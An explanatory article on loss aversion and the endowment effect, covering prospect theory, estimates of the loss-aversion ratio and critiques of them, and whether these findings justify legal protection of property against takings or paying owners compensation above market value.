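# Loss aversion and the endowment effect as evidence for protecting property expectations

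## What are loss aversion and the endowment effect?

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The endowment effect is the related finding that people ask more to give up a good they own than they would pay to acquire it. Psychologists and economists have studied both since around 1980, largely through choices about modest sums of money and ordinary goods. The findings bear on whether the pain of losing a plot of land, a water right or a sum of money counts against transferring it when it would do more good if someone else had it.

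If it does, a government that wants to raise total well-being has a reason to leave holdings where they are, even when other people could make better use of them. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the asymmetry between losses and gains, and on whether the asymmetry is in well-being or only in how people choose.

### Reference points and prices

Two colleagues each earn $50,000 this year. One earned $45,000 last year and the other earned $55,000. The first will probably see this year's salary as a gain and the second as a loss, because they have different reference points. A reference point is the level from which a person counts outcomes as gains or losses. It is often what the person already has, but it can also be what they expect. A worker who was counting on a $2,000 bonus and receives $500 may well feel $1,500 short. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argued that people usually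 think of fairly small outcomes as changes in their wealth, and seldom as new totals. For example, a driver who gets a $60 parking fine thinks of being $60 down, not of how much wealth they have left.

*The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) gives the standard illustration of the endowment effect. An economist they knew had bought good Bordeaux at about $10 a bottle, and years later each bottle would fetch $200 at auction. He occasionally drank some of it, but he would neither sell a bottle at $200 nor buy another at that price. His willingness to accept (the lowest price at which an owner would sell) was therefore above $200, and his willingness to pay (the highest price at which a non-owner would buy) was below it. In experiments with coffee mugs, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found that the median seller asked about twice what the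 median buyer offered.

Loss aversion is one explanation of such gaps. Suppose a person would get $5 worth of use from a mug, and losses weigh twice as much as gains for her. If she owns the mug, giving it up is a loss with a weight of $10, so she asks $10. If she does not own it, she will pay up to $5 if she treats the payment as ordinary spending, but only $2.50 if she also feels the payment as a loss, because each dollar then counts double. The same degree of loss aversion can therefore make her asking price either two or four times her buying price, so the two prices alone do not show how strong it is. Kahneman and colleagues favoured the first assumption, that buyers do not count money spent on normal purchases as a loss unless the price seems unusually high.

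The mug example also separates two parts of value. The $5 for use represents consumption utility. The further $5 that the owner demands represents gain-loss utility, which comes from comparing an outcome with the reference point. We cannot tell from a selling price whether this second part reflects the owner's well-being or only an apparent preference.

Kahneman and colleagues expected loss aversion to affect mainly the owners of goods bought for use. A wine merchant who sells the same Bordeaux at $200 does not experience the sale as a loss. Much of what people and firms own is held for sale, and on this account the endowment effect gives little reason to expect them to be especially attached to it.

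### The value function

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out the underlying theory, prospect theory, in 1979. Economists at the time relied on expected utility theory, in which a person assigns a utility to each possible level of final wealth, multiplies each utility by its probability, and prefers the gamble with the highest sum. In prospect theory, people instead value gains and losses relative to a reference point. The value curve is steeper for losses than for gains, and it flattens in both directions away from the reference point. A separate part of the theory, which applies only to risky choices, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or high ones too little.

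According to the theory of loss aversion, people should prefer an even chance of winning or losing $10 to an even chance of winning or losing $20, because the possible loss is smaller. Yechiam (2018) argues that psychologists read too much into the early evidence for this.

The 1979 theory described the shape of the curve. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave it a formula. For an outcome x, measured from the reference point:

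v(x) = x^α if x is zero or a gain

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β if x is a loss

The exponents α and β determine how quickly the curve flattens. When both are below 1, each additional dollar of gain or loss matters less than the last. The loss-aversion ratio, λ, measures how many times as heavily a loss weighs in people's choices as an equal gain, so a λ of 1 means no loss aversion. Strictly, λ equals that multiple at every stake size only when α and β are equal.

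The 1992 estimates put the median exponent at 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ at 2.25. With these values, a gain of 100 has a value of 100^0.88, or about +57.5, and a loss of 100 has a value of −2.25 × 57.5, or about −129. Doubling the amount does not quite double the value, since a gain of 200 comes to about +106 and a loss of 200 to about −238. The second hundred lost therefore matters less than the first, but still 2.25 times as much as the second hundred gained.

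These numbers have long been used, and they come from a small experiment. Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, who each completed three one-hour sessions at a computer. The students chose between a gamble and each of a list of sure amounts. In other problems, the gambles mixed gains with losses. The median student wanted a prize of $61 to accept an even chance of losing $25, $101 for a loss of $50, $202 for a loss of $100, and $280 for a loss of $150. The prize had to be roughly twice the loss, and the ratio fell slightly as the stakes rose.

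The fitted curve implies slightly more loss aversion than the students' choices show. Without probability weighting, the median parameters imply that it takes a prize of about $251 to balance a loss of $100, some $50 more than the students asked for. "About two" is therefore a safer summary of what this group did than 2.25, which is a parameter in a model of choice under risk. The students also received a flat $25 whatever they chose, so nobody in the study lost any money. Tversky and Kahneman defended the flat payment on the ground that, in their experience, paying people according to their choices had made little difference. Later estimates of λ, from much larger samples, vary considerably.

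### Choices without risk

Most transfers of property involve no gamble. Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, extended loss aversion to such cases. Their central assumption is that losses and disadvantages affect preferences more than gains and advantages do. In their theory, a person's ranking of two bundles of goods can change with the bundle she starts from, whereas in standard consumer theory it stays the same.

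In one of their examples, people imagined that a training post was about to end and that they had to choose between two new jobs. Job A offered limited contact with others and a 20-minute commute. Job D was moderately sociable and had a 60-minute commute. In one version, the training post had involved long stretches of isolation and a 10-minute commute, and 70 percent chose job A. In the other, it had offered plenty of pleasant company and an 80-minute commute, and only 33 percent chose A. The two new jobs were the same in both versions, but the losses they would bring were different. Someone used to a 10-minute commute loses 50 minutes by taking job D, whereas someone used to good company loses more of it by taking job A. Neither group could keep the training post, so a simple preference for keeping one's current job cannot explain the reversal.

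The same person may show loss aversion both in choices that involve risk and in choices that don't. Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann (2021), in *Individual-level loss aversion in riskless and risky choices*, measured both kinds among 660 customers of a car manufacturer and found that each varied substantially from person to person.

### Why diminishing marginal utility is a different thing

An economist might object that diminishing marginal utility already explains why losses weigh more than gains. Each further unit of wealth tends to add less well-being than the one before, so a loss reduces well-being more than an equal gain would increase it. A person already relies on the dollars she would lose, while any she gained would be extra.

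The objection is correct for large changes but barely applies to small ones. The table compares the ratio of loss to gain for a person whose utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth, a common textbook assumption, with the ratio in the 1992 value function.

| Change in wealth | Utility added by the gain (log) | Utility removed by the loss (log) | Loss ÷ gain (log) | Loss ÷ gain (value function, λ = 2.25) |
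|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00995 | 0.01005 | 1.01 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.0953 | 0.1054 | 1.11 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 0.405 | 0.693 | 1.71 | 2.25 |

The smooth curve produces a considerable asymmetry between gains and losses for a 50 percent change. The asymmetry almost disappears at 1 percent and shrinks towards zero for smaller changes, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. The value function has a kink at the reference point, where its steepness changes abruptly, so its asymmetry persists however small the change.

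Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, used this observation to show that the standard explanation leads to absurd conclusions. Many people would refuse an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. If diminishing marginal utility is the reason, then the 11 dollars above a person's present wealth must be worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as the 10 dollars below it. If she would also refuse the bet when she is $21 richer, the value of a dollar falls by another factor of 10/11, to about five-sixths of where it began. If she keeps refusing it as her wealth rises, a dollar on top of an extra $880 is worth at most 1/2,000 of a dollar at the starting point. Nobody's valuation of money falls that fast. The explanation has equally strange implications for large bets, since it implies that someone who at every level of wealth turns down an even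 chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum.

Loss aversion has no such consequence. A person who weighs losses somewhat more than twice as heavily as gains will refuse a single bet with an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200, but can accept a hundred such bets pooled together, because a net loss is then very unlikely. Rabin granted that diminishing marginal utility probably explains much of the dislike of very large risks. He attributed caution about small risks only partly to loss aversion, because people also tend to judge each bet in isolation.

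The 1992 experiment contains a more direct test. Students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some prize x, and named the x that made the two equally attractive. The median answer was $112, so it took a $62 increase in the prize to make up for a $30 increase in the loss. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to the fixed amounts, so that students compared an even chance of $50 or $120 with an even chance of $20 or x. The median answer was $149, which means that a $30 drop in the lower amount now needed only a $29 rise in the higher one. The extra $70 can hardly have changed what money was worth to these students, but it moved every outcome to the gain side of the reference point, and the two-to-one ratio disappeared. In a second pair of problems, the ratio fell less sharply, from 2.01 to 1.35. More recently, in *Prospect theory’s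 loss aversion is robust to stake size*, Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2023) tested for loss aversion at small stakes with a method that separates it from the curvature of the value function and from the weighting of probabilities, and found that it persists.

Diminishing marginal utility and loss aversion can support opposite conclusions about redistributing property. Under diminishing marginal utility, it makes no difference who held a thing first. If one person has $150,000, another has $50,000, and both have logarithmic utility, moving $50,000 from the richer to the poorer lowers the first person's utility by 0.405 and raises the second's by 0.693, so total utility rises. Under loss aversion, it matters that the richer person held the money first. This counts against the transfer, though it may not be enough to outweigh the gain.

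### What a weight in a choice measures

Every λ mentioned so far comes from people's choices. In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguished two meanings of "utility" that are easy to confuse here. Decision utility is the weight an outcome gets in a choice. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels when it happens, which is close to what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word. The wine owner's refusal to sell at $200 reveals his decision utility, but it is at best indirect evidence of how he would feel a month after the bottle had gone.

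The price an owner demands for something can differ systematically from how much losing it would affect her. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) pointed out that people underestimate how far they will adapt to changed circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to. An owner naming a selling price is attending to the loss, so her price may well overstate its effect on her, though it could also be accurate. Anyone who defends protecting holdings on welfare grounds needs to establish which is true, unless they hold that preferences matter in their own right, regardless of how the outcomes feel.

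The remaining terms concern the recipient of a transfer. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and is assumed, for the sake of argument, to have a welfare of its own. A super-beneficiary is a being far more efficient than any human at turning resources into well-being. The benefit multiple, k, is the consumption utility a recipient gets from one unit of resources divided by the consumption utility the present holder gets from it. For example, k is 10 if a recipient would get ten times as much consumption utility from a given supply of electricity as the household that now uses it. k excludes any gain-loss utility on either side.

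## How do they become an argument for leaving holdings alone?

Experiments with mugs and gambles do not tell a government what to do with land. Getting from one to the other takes an argument in four steps:

1. Owners treat what they hold as their reference point.
2. An owner therefore experiences a taking (here, any transfer she has not agreed to) as a loss, while the recipient experiences a gain.
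3. Losses reduce well-being more than equal gains increase it.
4. A transfer between two otherwise similar people, who would get the same use from the property, therefore lowers total well-being.

Experimental evidence supports the first premise, at least for small goods. In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) gave each student in one class a coffee mug and each student in another a large Swiss chocolate bar. After they filled in a short questionnaire, he offered them a swap. Of the students who began with mugs, 89 percent kept them, while only 10 percent of those who began with chocolate traded it for a mug. In a third class, where students simply chose between the two, 56 percent took the mug. Brief ownership was apparently enough to make an item the reference point.

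The third premise is more doubtful because the evidence for λ comes from choices, and people may choose as if a loss will hurt more than it does. We can still see what the argument would achieve if it worked by assuming that λ measures a difference in well-being and equals 2, a round figure that later estimates may not support.

### When a transfer raises the total

Say the present holder gets c units of consumption utility from a plot of land. If she loses it, she loses c in use and a further (λ − 1)c in gain-loss utility, or λc in all. The recipient gains k times c. The change in total well-being is therefore:

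kc − λc = (k − λ)c

This is positive only if k is greater than λ. The same test applies if human recipients also enjoy gaining as such, because λ is the ratio of the full weight of a loss to the full weight of a gain. The table shows three cases in which c is 10 and λ is 2.

| k | Recipient gains | Holder loses | Change in total | Change if λ were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | −10 | 0 |
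| 1.5 | 15 | 20 | −5 | +5 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | +10 | +20 |

Loss aversion changes whether the transfer raises total well-being only when k is between 1 and 2. When k is 3, the transfer still raises total well-being, but only by half as much as it would without loss aversion.

Diminishing marginal utility can easily push k above 2. For the two people with $150,000 and $50,000 and logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth three times as much to the poorer person, so k starts at 3 and the first dollars transferred pass the test. k then falls as money moves, reaching 2 after about $16,700, when the richer person has twice as much as the poorer one. Without loss aversion, further transfers would keep raising total utility until each had $100,000. Loss aversion therefore protects about two-thirds of the $50,000 that full equality would cost the richer person.

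Transfers that pass the test can often happen voluntarily. If money is worth the same to both parties, a recipient with a k of 3 would pay up to 30 for the plot, and the owner would sell for anything above 20. With a k of 1.5, they could not agree on a price. Compulsory transfers matter mainly when the people who would benefit cannot afford the price, or when a project needs many adjoining plots and a single owner can block it.

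### From Bentham to demoralization costs

Bentham's *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* already stated as an axiom that losing is worse than not gaining. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, he argued that people plan their lives around what they own, so taking it hurts them, and legislators should therefore maintain whatever distribution of property exists. He applied this even to a country where the people who worked the land were slaves. Few people would agree with him about that, but the four premises don't depend on how owners got what they have, so they support protecting a thief's heirs as much as anyone else.

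Bentham also thought that attacks on property alarm other owners and discourage them from working. In 1967 the legal scholar Frank Michelman counted both the injury to the owner and the effect on others as "demoralization costs". *Property's Morale* (Davidson, 2011) quotes his definition, which includes the distress of owners who realize that nobody will compensate them and the value of future production that society loses because those owners, their sympathizers and worried onlookers become discouraged or rebellious.

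The second part of this cost does not depend on loss aversion. A farmer who weighs gains and losses equally will still plant less if she thinks someone may seize the harvest. Michelman wrote twelve years before prospect theory, and his argument would still hold if λ were 1.

Michelman's method of measurement, however, leaves room for loss aversion. Cohen and Knetsch (1992), in *Judicial Choice and Disparities between Measures of Economic Values*, quote a passage in which he valued the benefits of a public measure at what the gainers would pay for it and the costs at what the losers would demand to accept it. These amounts can differ greatly. Cohen and Knetsch cite a survey in which duck hunters would pay an average of $247 to save a marsh but would demand $1,044 to accept its loss. Suppose draining the marsh brought other people benefits of $600 per hunter. Those benefits would exceed the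 hunters' loss if it were valued at $247, but not if it were valued at $1,044, as Michelman's method requires.

We can also include onlookers' reactions in the test. If onlookers lose d units of utility for every unit of consumption utility the owner loses, the condition becomes k > λ + d. With a λ of 2 and a d of 0.5, the recipient would need to get more than 2.5 times as much use from the property as its owner does.

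But d could also be negative. Davidson, a law professor, argued that lawyers who defend settled expectations overlook people who are reluctant to invest because they fear that the law will stay the same when circumstances change. These people want the legal system to respond to shocks, adjust rights by a fair procedure, and protect those whom a majority might exclude. After the financial crisis, for instance, some potential home buyers stayed out of the market because they feared further shocks. A change in the law can reassure such people, which Davidson called a morale benefit. If a few old families held rights to most of a valley's river, cutting their allotments in a drought would alarm some owners elsewhere, but it might encourage newcomers to plant orchards, because they would know that the state would not let their trees die. Davidson accepted that the fear of instability is real and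 that people differ in which assurance they need. Both the size and the sign of d therefore depend on the taking.

### Does the law already follow the argument?

Several legal scholars have noticed that courts and constitutions treat losses as more serious than missed gains. Ellickson (1989), in *Bringing Culture and Human Frailty to Rational Actors*, suggested that a right can "vest" psychologically when its owner comes to see it as something she has rather than as a prospect. A farmer would probably mind losing her crops more than losing development rights with the same market value. Ellickson found a similar distinction in takings law. At the time, the US Supreme Court treated any permanent physical invasion by the government as a taking, however trivial, but seldom treated limits on future land use as takings, even when they greatly reduced the land's value. A developer's project was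 protected from new rules once she had obtained a key permit or finished an early stage of construction, such as the foundation, by which point she probably regarded the building as hers.

Cohen and Knetsch went further, arguing that because people value losses far more than forgone gains, it is both efficient and fair for courts to presume against transfers of wealth without consent. They used this presumption to explain some odd-looking rules in Anglo-Canadian law. Suppose a dealer lets a customer drive away a car but keeps ownership until the customer has paid in full. The customer dishonestly resells it to a third person, who pays $500 down. The third person keeps the car if she has collected it by the time the dealer finds out; otherwise, the dealer gets it back.

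In another of their puzzles, a customer buys jewellery in instalments, pays $1,300 and then defaults. Courts usually let the seller keep the money if the contract allows it, but they often refuse to enforce a contract that requires a customer who has paid nothing to pay $1,300 on default. The sum is the same in both cases, and courts tend to leave it with whoever already has it.

These cases are consistent with the argument, but they could also have other explanations. It may be easier to establish who has a car than who was promised it, and leaving money where it is saves the cost of collecting it. Cohen and Knetsch themselves mentioned the common view that such rules reflect the political power and class bias of the people who make them. Even if loss aversion shaped the law, that would not show that the law raises well-being.

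Zamir (2012), in *Loss Aversion and the Law*, pointed out a larger-scale imbalance in how the law treats government taking and giving. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, but no clause requires it to charge people to whom it gives property or valuable permissions. If a city rezones a street so that one landowner can build twenty storeys instead of three, she may become rich at no cost. Governments can recover some of these benefits, but Zamir found the legal controls on such benefits much weaker than the controls on takings.

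In Zamir's view, loss aversion explains the difference better than the usual explanations do. The owner who loses land resents it, whereas everyone else sees the neighbour's windfall as a gain they did not get, if they notice it at all. One of the usual explanations is that a constitution should guard above all against politicians who use the state to punish their enemies. Zamir replied that politicians are probably more interested in rewarding themselves and their friends, so unpaid-for gifts should be the greater danger. Another is that it is harder to say what counts as a gift than as a taking, but similar criteria could serve for both.

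This is plausible as psychology, but it justifies a much smaller imbalance than the one Zamir described. If λ is 2, a missed gain counts half as much as an equal loss. A city that gives away building rights it could have sold for $1 million has deprived its residents of $1 million worth of services, which matters in a welfare calculation even if none of them feels it as a loss. Zamir acknowledged that losses merely loom larger than gains in people's minds, while law and everyday morality distinguish more sharply between harming people and failing to help them. He suggested that a simple rule against harming others may have been easier to follow than a finely graded one.

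He did think loss aversion could justify some of this law as well as explain it. He argued that, other things being equal, it is better for the law to withhold a benefit than to take one away, and that anyone considering a reform should give more weight to the losses of those it hurts than to the gains of those it helps.

### Choosing a rule before knowing who owns what

Owners benefit from strong protection for property, so their support for it proves little. Procaccia and Segal (2001), in *Super Majoritarianism and the Endowment Effect*, asked what rule people would choose if they did not yet know what they would own. People in their imaginary society know their own tastes and think they are equally likely to end up in anyone's position. If they dislike risk, each would rather have the average holding than a random one, so even selfish people choose equality. A simple majority can vote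 for equality later, provided that more than half the population has less than the average amount of every good. On these assumptions, people have no reason to give property special protection in a constitution.

The result changes when Procaccia and Segal add the endowment effect. In their model, people hold money and land, and only for land does a loss from their current holding matter more to them than an equal gain. People choosing in advance still want everyone to have the same amount of money, but they want land to move only from the largest holders to the smallest, with everyone in between keeping what they have. A simple majority would redistribute more than this, so they would want a constitution that requires a larger majority before the state can take land.

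In their numerical example, utility from land rises with the square root of the amount, and gains above a person's holding count half as much as losses below it. This is the test k > λ with a λ of 2. Three people own 1,600, 1,200 and 900 units of land. The largest holder would lose 1/80 of a unit of utility per unit of land given up. The smallest would gain 1/60 in consumption utility, so k is about 1.3, but that gain counts as only 1/120, so no land should be transferred. If the largest holder instead has 4,900 units, she loses only 1/140 per unit, k is about 2.3, and the best policy is to transfer 260 units from her to the smallest holder. Without the endowment effect, the three would share the land equally, and she would give up about 2,567 units. The endowment effect therefore lets her keep about nine-tenths of that amount, even though she starts with more than five times as much land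 as the smallest holder.

Procaccia and Segal confined this protection to tangible goods that people own for personal use. They used this limit to explain why the US government can tax incomes by ordinary legislation but must pay for land it takes. The limit also excludes shares in public companies, which their owners hold as interchangeable units of wealth, so a large part of modern fortunes would get no special protection under the model.

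The limit is easier to defend for sales than for confiscation. A shareholder or wine merchant who sells at the market price has lost nothing, but a shareholder is poorer if the state seizes her shares without paying. The students who wanted about $200 to risk losing $100 showed loss aversion with money alone. Procaccia and Segal conceded in a footnote only that the effect is stronger for goods than for money, not that it is absent for money. Their model also leaves out the effect of redistribution on people's willingness to work, and it does not determine how large the majority should be.

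Even if people choosing rules in advance wanted to restrict takings, they might not want to compensate owners generously for those that go ahead. Fischel (1995), in *The offer/ask disparity and just compensation for takings*, considered the gap between buying and selling prices from the standpoint of people choosing a constitution. They would be future taxpayers as well as future owners, so they would not necessarily set compensation at the owner's selling price.

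Suppose one household in 100 will lose a plot of land, and nobody knows which. The plot has a market value of $100,000, but its owner would ask $200,000 for it. Compensation at market value costs each household $1,000 in tax, and compensation at the asking price costs $2,000. The extra $1,000 buys each household a 1 percent chance of an extra $100,000. That is worth having only if a dollar will matter more to the household after it has lost the plot. But once the household has received the market price, it is as rich as it was before. It may be sad about the loss, but it has no reason to insure against that sadness unless money would relieve it.

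Taxpayers can be loss averse too. The 1992 value function implies that spreading a loss across many people increases the total harm, whereas one of Bentham's axioms was that spreading it reduces the total harm. One person's loss of $100 has a value of about −129, but 100 people's losses of $1 have a combined value of −225. If taxpayers feel even a small tax rise as a loss, compensating the owner may create more gain-loss disutility than it removes. This problem doesn't arise if they treat the tax as ordinary spending.

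Procaccia and Segal's model provides the best reply to objections of this kind. They argued that the endowment effect matters even for people who do not yet own any land, because they will become attached to whatever they turn out to own, and that anyone choosing a rule for that future should take the later losses into account. This is a good reason to count attachments that do not exist yet, just as a couple choosing a house might allow for children they do not yet have.

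But this does not justify paying owners their selling price. In the model, everyone should end up with the same amount of money whatever happens to their land, because the usefulness of money does not depend on how much land a person has. People choosing in advance would want the state to take less land, but not to pay a premium for the land it did take.

### What protection would follow?

The argument does not support an absolute ban on takings. With a λ of 2, a ban would stop the harmful transfer in which k is 1.5, but it would also stop the beneficial one in which k is 3. Someone who favours a ban needs a further reason, such as a belief that officials will exaggerate k whenever they want a piece of land. Requiring a large majority is less drastic, because an exceptionally valuable transfer might still be approved.

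Payment above market value looks like a natural compromise. Most owners value their homes at more than the market price, or they would already have sold them, but loss aversion is only one possible reason. A house may suit its owner's wheelchair or stand next door to her sister, and these advantages are part of its consumption utility. In *Just Undercompensation*, Lee (2013) considered compensation for lost autonomy separately from compensation for lost sentimental value. In *Just Enough*, a response to Lee, Fennell (2013) pointed out that we need to identify what market value leaves out before we ask whether the omission is unfair, and that whether and how to correct it is a further question.

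Suppose a statute set compensation for a principal residence at 125 percent of its market value. The owner of a $300,000 house would receive $375,000. If she would have asked $600,000, the premium covers only a quarter of the difference. A neighbour with a similar house who was about to sell anyway would also receive $75,000 more than the market value. Restricting the premium to principal residences would at least direct the money to goods that people own for use, where the evidence for the endowment effect is strongest. But a fixed percentage does not vary with an owner's attachment, and if courts asked owners how attached they were, owners would have an incentive to exaggerate.

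Some reasons to compensate owners do not depend on λ. *Uncompensated Takings* argues that payment is essential to making takings legitimate and that the inefficiencies critics attribute to it are probably negligible. Such an argument can support compensation at market value even if losses hurt no more than gains please.

Loss aversion most clearly supports a policy of leaving present holdings alone and distributing new wealth where it will do the most good. Suppose a new reservoir supplies previously unused water. One farmer would get 10 units of consumption utility from a given share, and another would get 15. Since neither has anything to lose, the test is whether k is greater than 1. Here k is 1.5, so the water should go to the second farmer. If the first farmer had been using the water for years, k would still be 1.5, but with a λ of 2 she should keep it.

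Governments can sometimes treat old property in a similar way if they give enough notice. Zamir suggested that a law reducing an entitlement might apply only to people who have not yet acquired it. Bentham thought that owners who knew beforehand how much they would have to give up would feel a lesser pain than disappointment. For example, a land tax that begins with the next buyer would take nothing that the buyer had counted on keeping. But the present owner might still lose, because buyers who expect the tax will offer her less for the land.

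People soon come to expect a share of new wealth. Zamir noted that a person who is left out when everyone else receives a benefit may see this as a loss. The first farmer might start to count on water from the reservoir while engineers are still building it, and borrow money to plant a crop that needs more water. If the government wants to give the water to whoever can make the best use of it, it should announce that rule before she starts to count on receiving any.

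## How large and how reliable is loss aversion in choices?

The case for leaving holdings alone has so far rested on the assumption that losses weigh twice as much as gains (λ = 2). The exact figure matters most for moderately useful transfers. If a neighbour would get one and a half times as much use from a field as its owner does, transferring the field lowers total well-being when λ is 2 but raises it when λ is 1.3. Meta-analyses of experiments have produced averages close to each of these values, some near 2 and others near 1.3.

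### From a choice to a number

Suppose someone accepts an even chance of winning $100 or losing $25 but refuses when the possible loss is $50. If she values money in proportion to the amount and gives both chances the same weight, accepting the first gamble means that 100 is more than 25λ, so her λ is below 4. Refusing the second means that 100 is less than 50λ, so her λ is above 2. Further offers, with losses of $30 or $40, would narrow the range. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, divided the gain by the smallest loss a person refused. With only the two original offers, this method would give her a λ of 2, the bottom of the range.

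Estimates of λ depend on the assumptions behind them. Someone who is indifferent to an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50 has a λ of 2 if her value function is linear. If it flattens as the 1992 estimates suggest, with an exponent of 0.88 for both gains and losses, her λ is 2^0.88, or about 1.84. If she gives the chance of losing more weight than the equal chance of winning, some of her apparent loss aversion is due to probability weighting. Gambles that offer only gains or only losses cannot be used to estimate λ, because it does not appear in the calculation for gains and multiplies every outcome equally for losses.

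### The average across studies

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, gathered 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles, reported between 1992 and 2017. They estimated a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value is between 1.820 and 2.102. This mean is a little below the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to their 25 students, and well above 1.

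According to the working paper that preceded the article, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), about half of the 185 studies drew their participants from universities, and more than four in five used money as the reward. Just over half were laboratory experiments. The rest included experiments with farmers, data from television game shows and one study of monkeys. Brown and colleagues gave more weight to precise estimates. They also allowed for similarities between estimates from the same paper, since a single paper could supply as many as 53 of the 607.

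The interval around the mean is narrow because there are so many studies, but their results differ widely. Brown and colleagues' estimate of the spread between papers implies that about 95 percent of papers would have an underlying λ between 0.9 and 3.8. They tried to explain these differences by characteristics such as the kind of participants, the reward and the method. Field experiments produced higher estimates than laboratory experiments, and samples of the general population produced higher estimates than samples of students. But all the characteristics they recorded together accounted for only 14.4 percent of the variation.

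More than a hundred of the estimates are not strictly comparable because they came from models in which the value function can flatten at different rates for gains and losses. When the rates differ, λ depends on the unit of money. With exponents of 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, a person whose λ is 2 in dollars has a λ of about 1.26 in cents, although she makes the same choices.

The estimate also depends on whether researchers use the mean or the median of participants' individual λs. In the 85 cases where Brown and colleagues had both, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. A few very cautious people raise the mean considerably, because someone who refuses almost every gamble can have a λ of 10 or more, while nobody's can fall below zero.

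Researchers may also leave a study unpublished if it shows no loss aversion, which would inflate the average. Brown and colleagues plotted each estimate against its precision and found that, among the imprecise estimates, large ones were much more common than small ones, which is the usual warning sign of this bias. But λ cannot fall below zero and has no upper limit, so the plot would probably look lopsided even if researchers published everything. Brown and colleagues also compared published papers with 20 that were unpublished when they collected their data. The unpublished estimates were about 0.27 lower, at roughly 1.7, though chance could explain the difference. Brown and colleagues treated 1.7 as a lower bound, which seems too confident because 20 papers is a small sample and neither group includes studies that researchers abandoned before writing them up.

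Walasek, Mullett and Stewart reached a much lower average, 1.31, in 2018. They used only published experiments with gambles that mixed gains and losses, and only those for which they could get the original data, which left 19 estimates from 17 articles. They fitted the same model to every set of data, whereas Brown and colleagues used the λ that each paper had reported. The gap between the two averages could come from the choice of studies or from the refitting. Using one model has the advantage of removing differences that are due only to how researchers analysed their data, but 19 estimates are few. Zeif and Yechiam pointed out that only six of them showed statistically significant loss aversion.

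A third average comes from studies of shopping, which usually involves no gamble. According to Brown and colleagues, Neumann and Böckenholt combined 109 estimates from 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands. They found a λ of 1.49 in a basic model and 1.73 in one that allowed for more of the differences between studies. The field in the opening example would just pass the test at 1.49 but fail it at 1.73.

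Most of prospect theory has replicated well. In 2020, Ruggeri and colleagues put the questions from the 1979 paper to about 4,000 people in 19 countries, and most of the original patterns reappeared. But nearly all of those questions involved only gains or only losses, so the replication supports what the theory says about risk and probability but provides very little evidence about λ.

### What the critics dispute

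If λ is above 1, a person should normally refuse an even chance of winning or losing the same amount. Yechiam and Hochman reviewed 24 studies that used such gambles and found loss aversion on average in only four. Lejarraga, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues noted in *The attention–aversion gap* that in all four, the researchers told participants the possible outcomes and their probabilities. In 13 of the other studies, participants had to learn from experience, for example by choosing repeatedly between two options and seeing what each one paid, and none of these studies found loss aversion.

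This is a serious problem for the claim that loss aversion affects every kind of choice, but a less serious one for the case against takings. An owner usually learns about a proposed taking from a letter or public notice that describes what she will lose, and few people lose their homes often enough to learn from experience how bad the loss is. The 13 studies may be a better guide to the choices of a farmer whose water allotment rises and falls every year, since she has repeated experience of gains and losses.

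Yechiam doubted the 1970s studies that Kahneman and Tversky had cited in support of loss aversion. In 2018, Gal and Rucker went further, arguing that loss aversion owes much of its standing to its intuitive appeal among behavioural scientists, who read it into everyday situations where it may not apply. People who keep what they have, for instance, may simply prefer not to act. Gal called loss aversion "a fallacy". In *Kahneman and Tversky’s “debatable” loss aversion assumption*, the blogger Collins, who is himself sceptical about some findings in behavioural science, was not fully convinced by these criticisms, least of all by Gal and Rucker's stronger statements.

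A preference for inaction could explain why someone keeps a mug or turns down a bet. It seems less able to explain the choices of the students in the 1992 experiment who compared two gambles. Neither gamble let them keep things as they were, yet they still wanted about two dollars more in prize money for each additional dollar of possible loss. Gal and Rucker's complaint is strongest against people who cite every reluctance to trade as further proof of loss aversion.

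Lejarraga and colleagues took a position between the two sides. They found that people pay more attention to losses than to gains even when their choices show no loss aversion, using data from experiments that recorded which payoffs people examined and for how long. They suggested that attention to losses is necessary for loss-averse choices but does not always lead to them. If so, an owner might worry a lot about a proposed taking and still be willing to sell at an ordinary price.

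### How the choice of gambles affects λ

In 2015, Walasek and Stewart changed people's apparent loss aversion by changing the gambles they saw. According to Lejarraga and colleagues, people seemed loss averse when gains went up to $40 and losses up to $20. When both went up to $20, the loss aversion disappeared, and Walasek and Stewart could also reverse it. Their explanation is that people judge an amount by how it ranks among other amounts they have seen. A $20 loss is the worst among losses up to $20, but a $20 gain is only middling among gains up to $40. André and de Langhe later objected that people in different conditions had faced different gambles, so the λs from those conditions were not comparable.

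In 2020, Mrkva and colleagues accepted that the strength of loss aversion depends on various moderators, but argued that it exists even for small sums. They offered gambles to a very large sample of people, such as an even chance of winning 6 euros or losing an amount that rose in 1-euro steps from 2 to 7 euros. The average λ was above 1 in all their studies and above 2.25 in most of them. Older people tended to be more loss averse.

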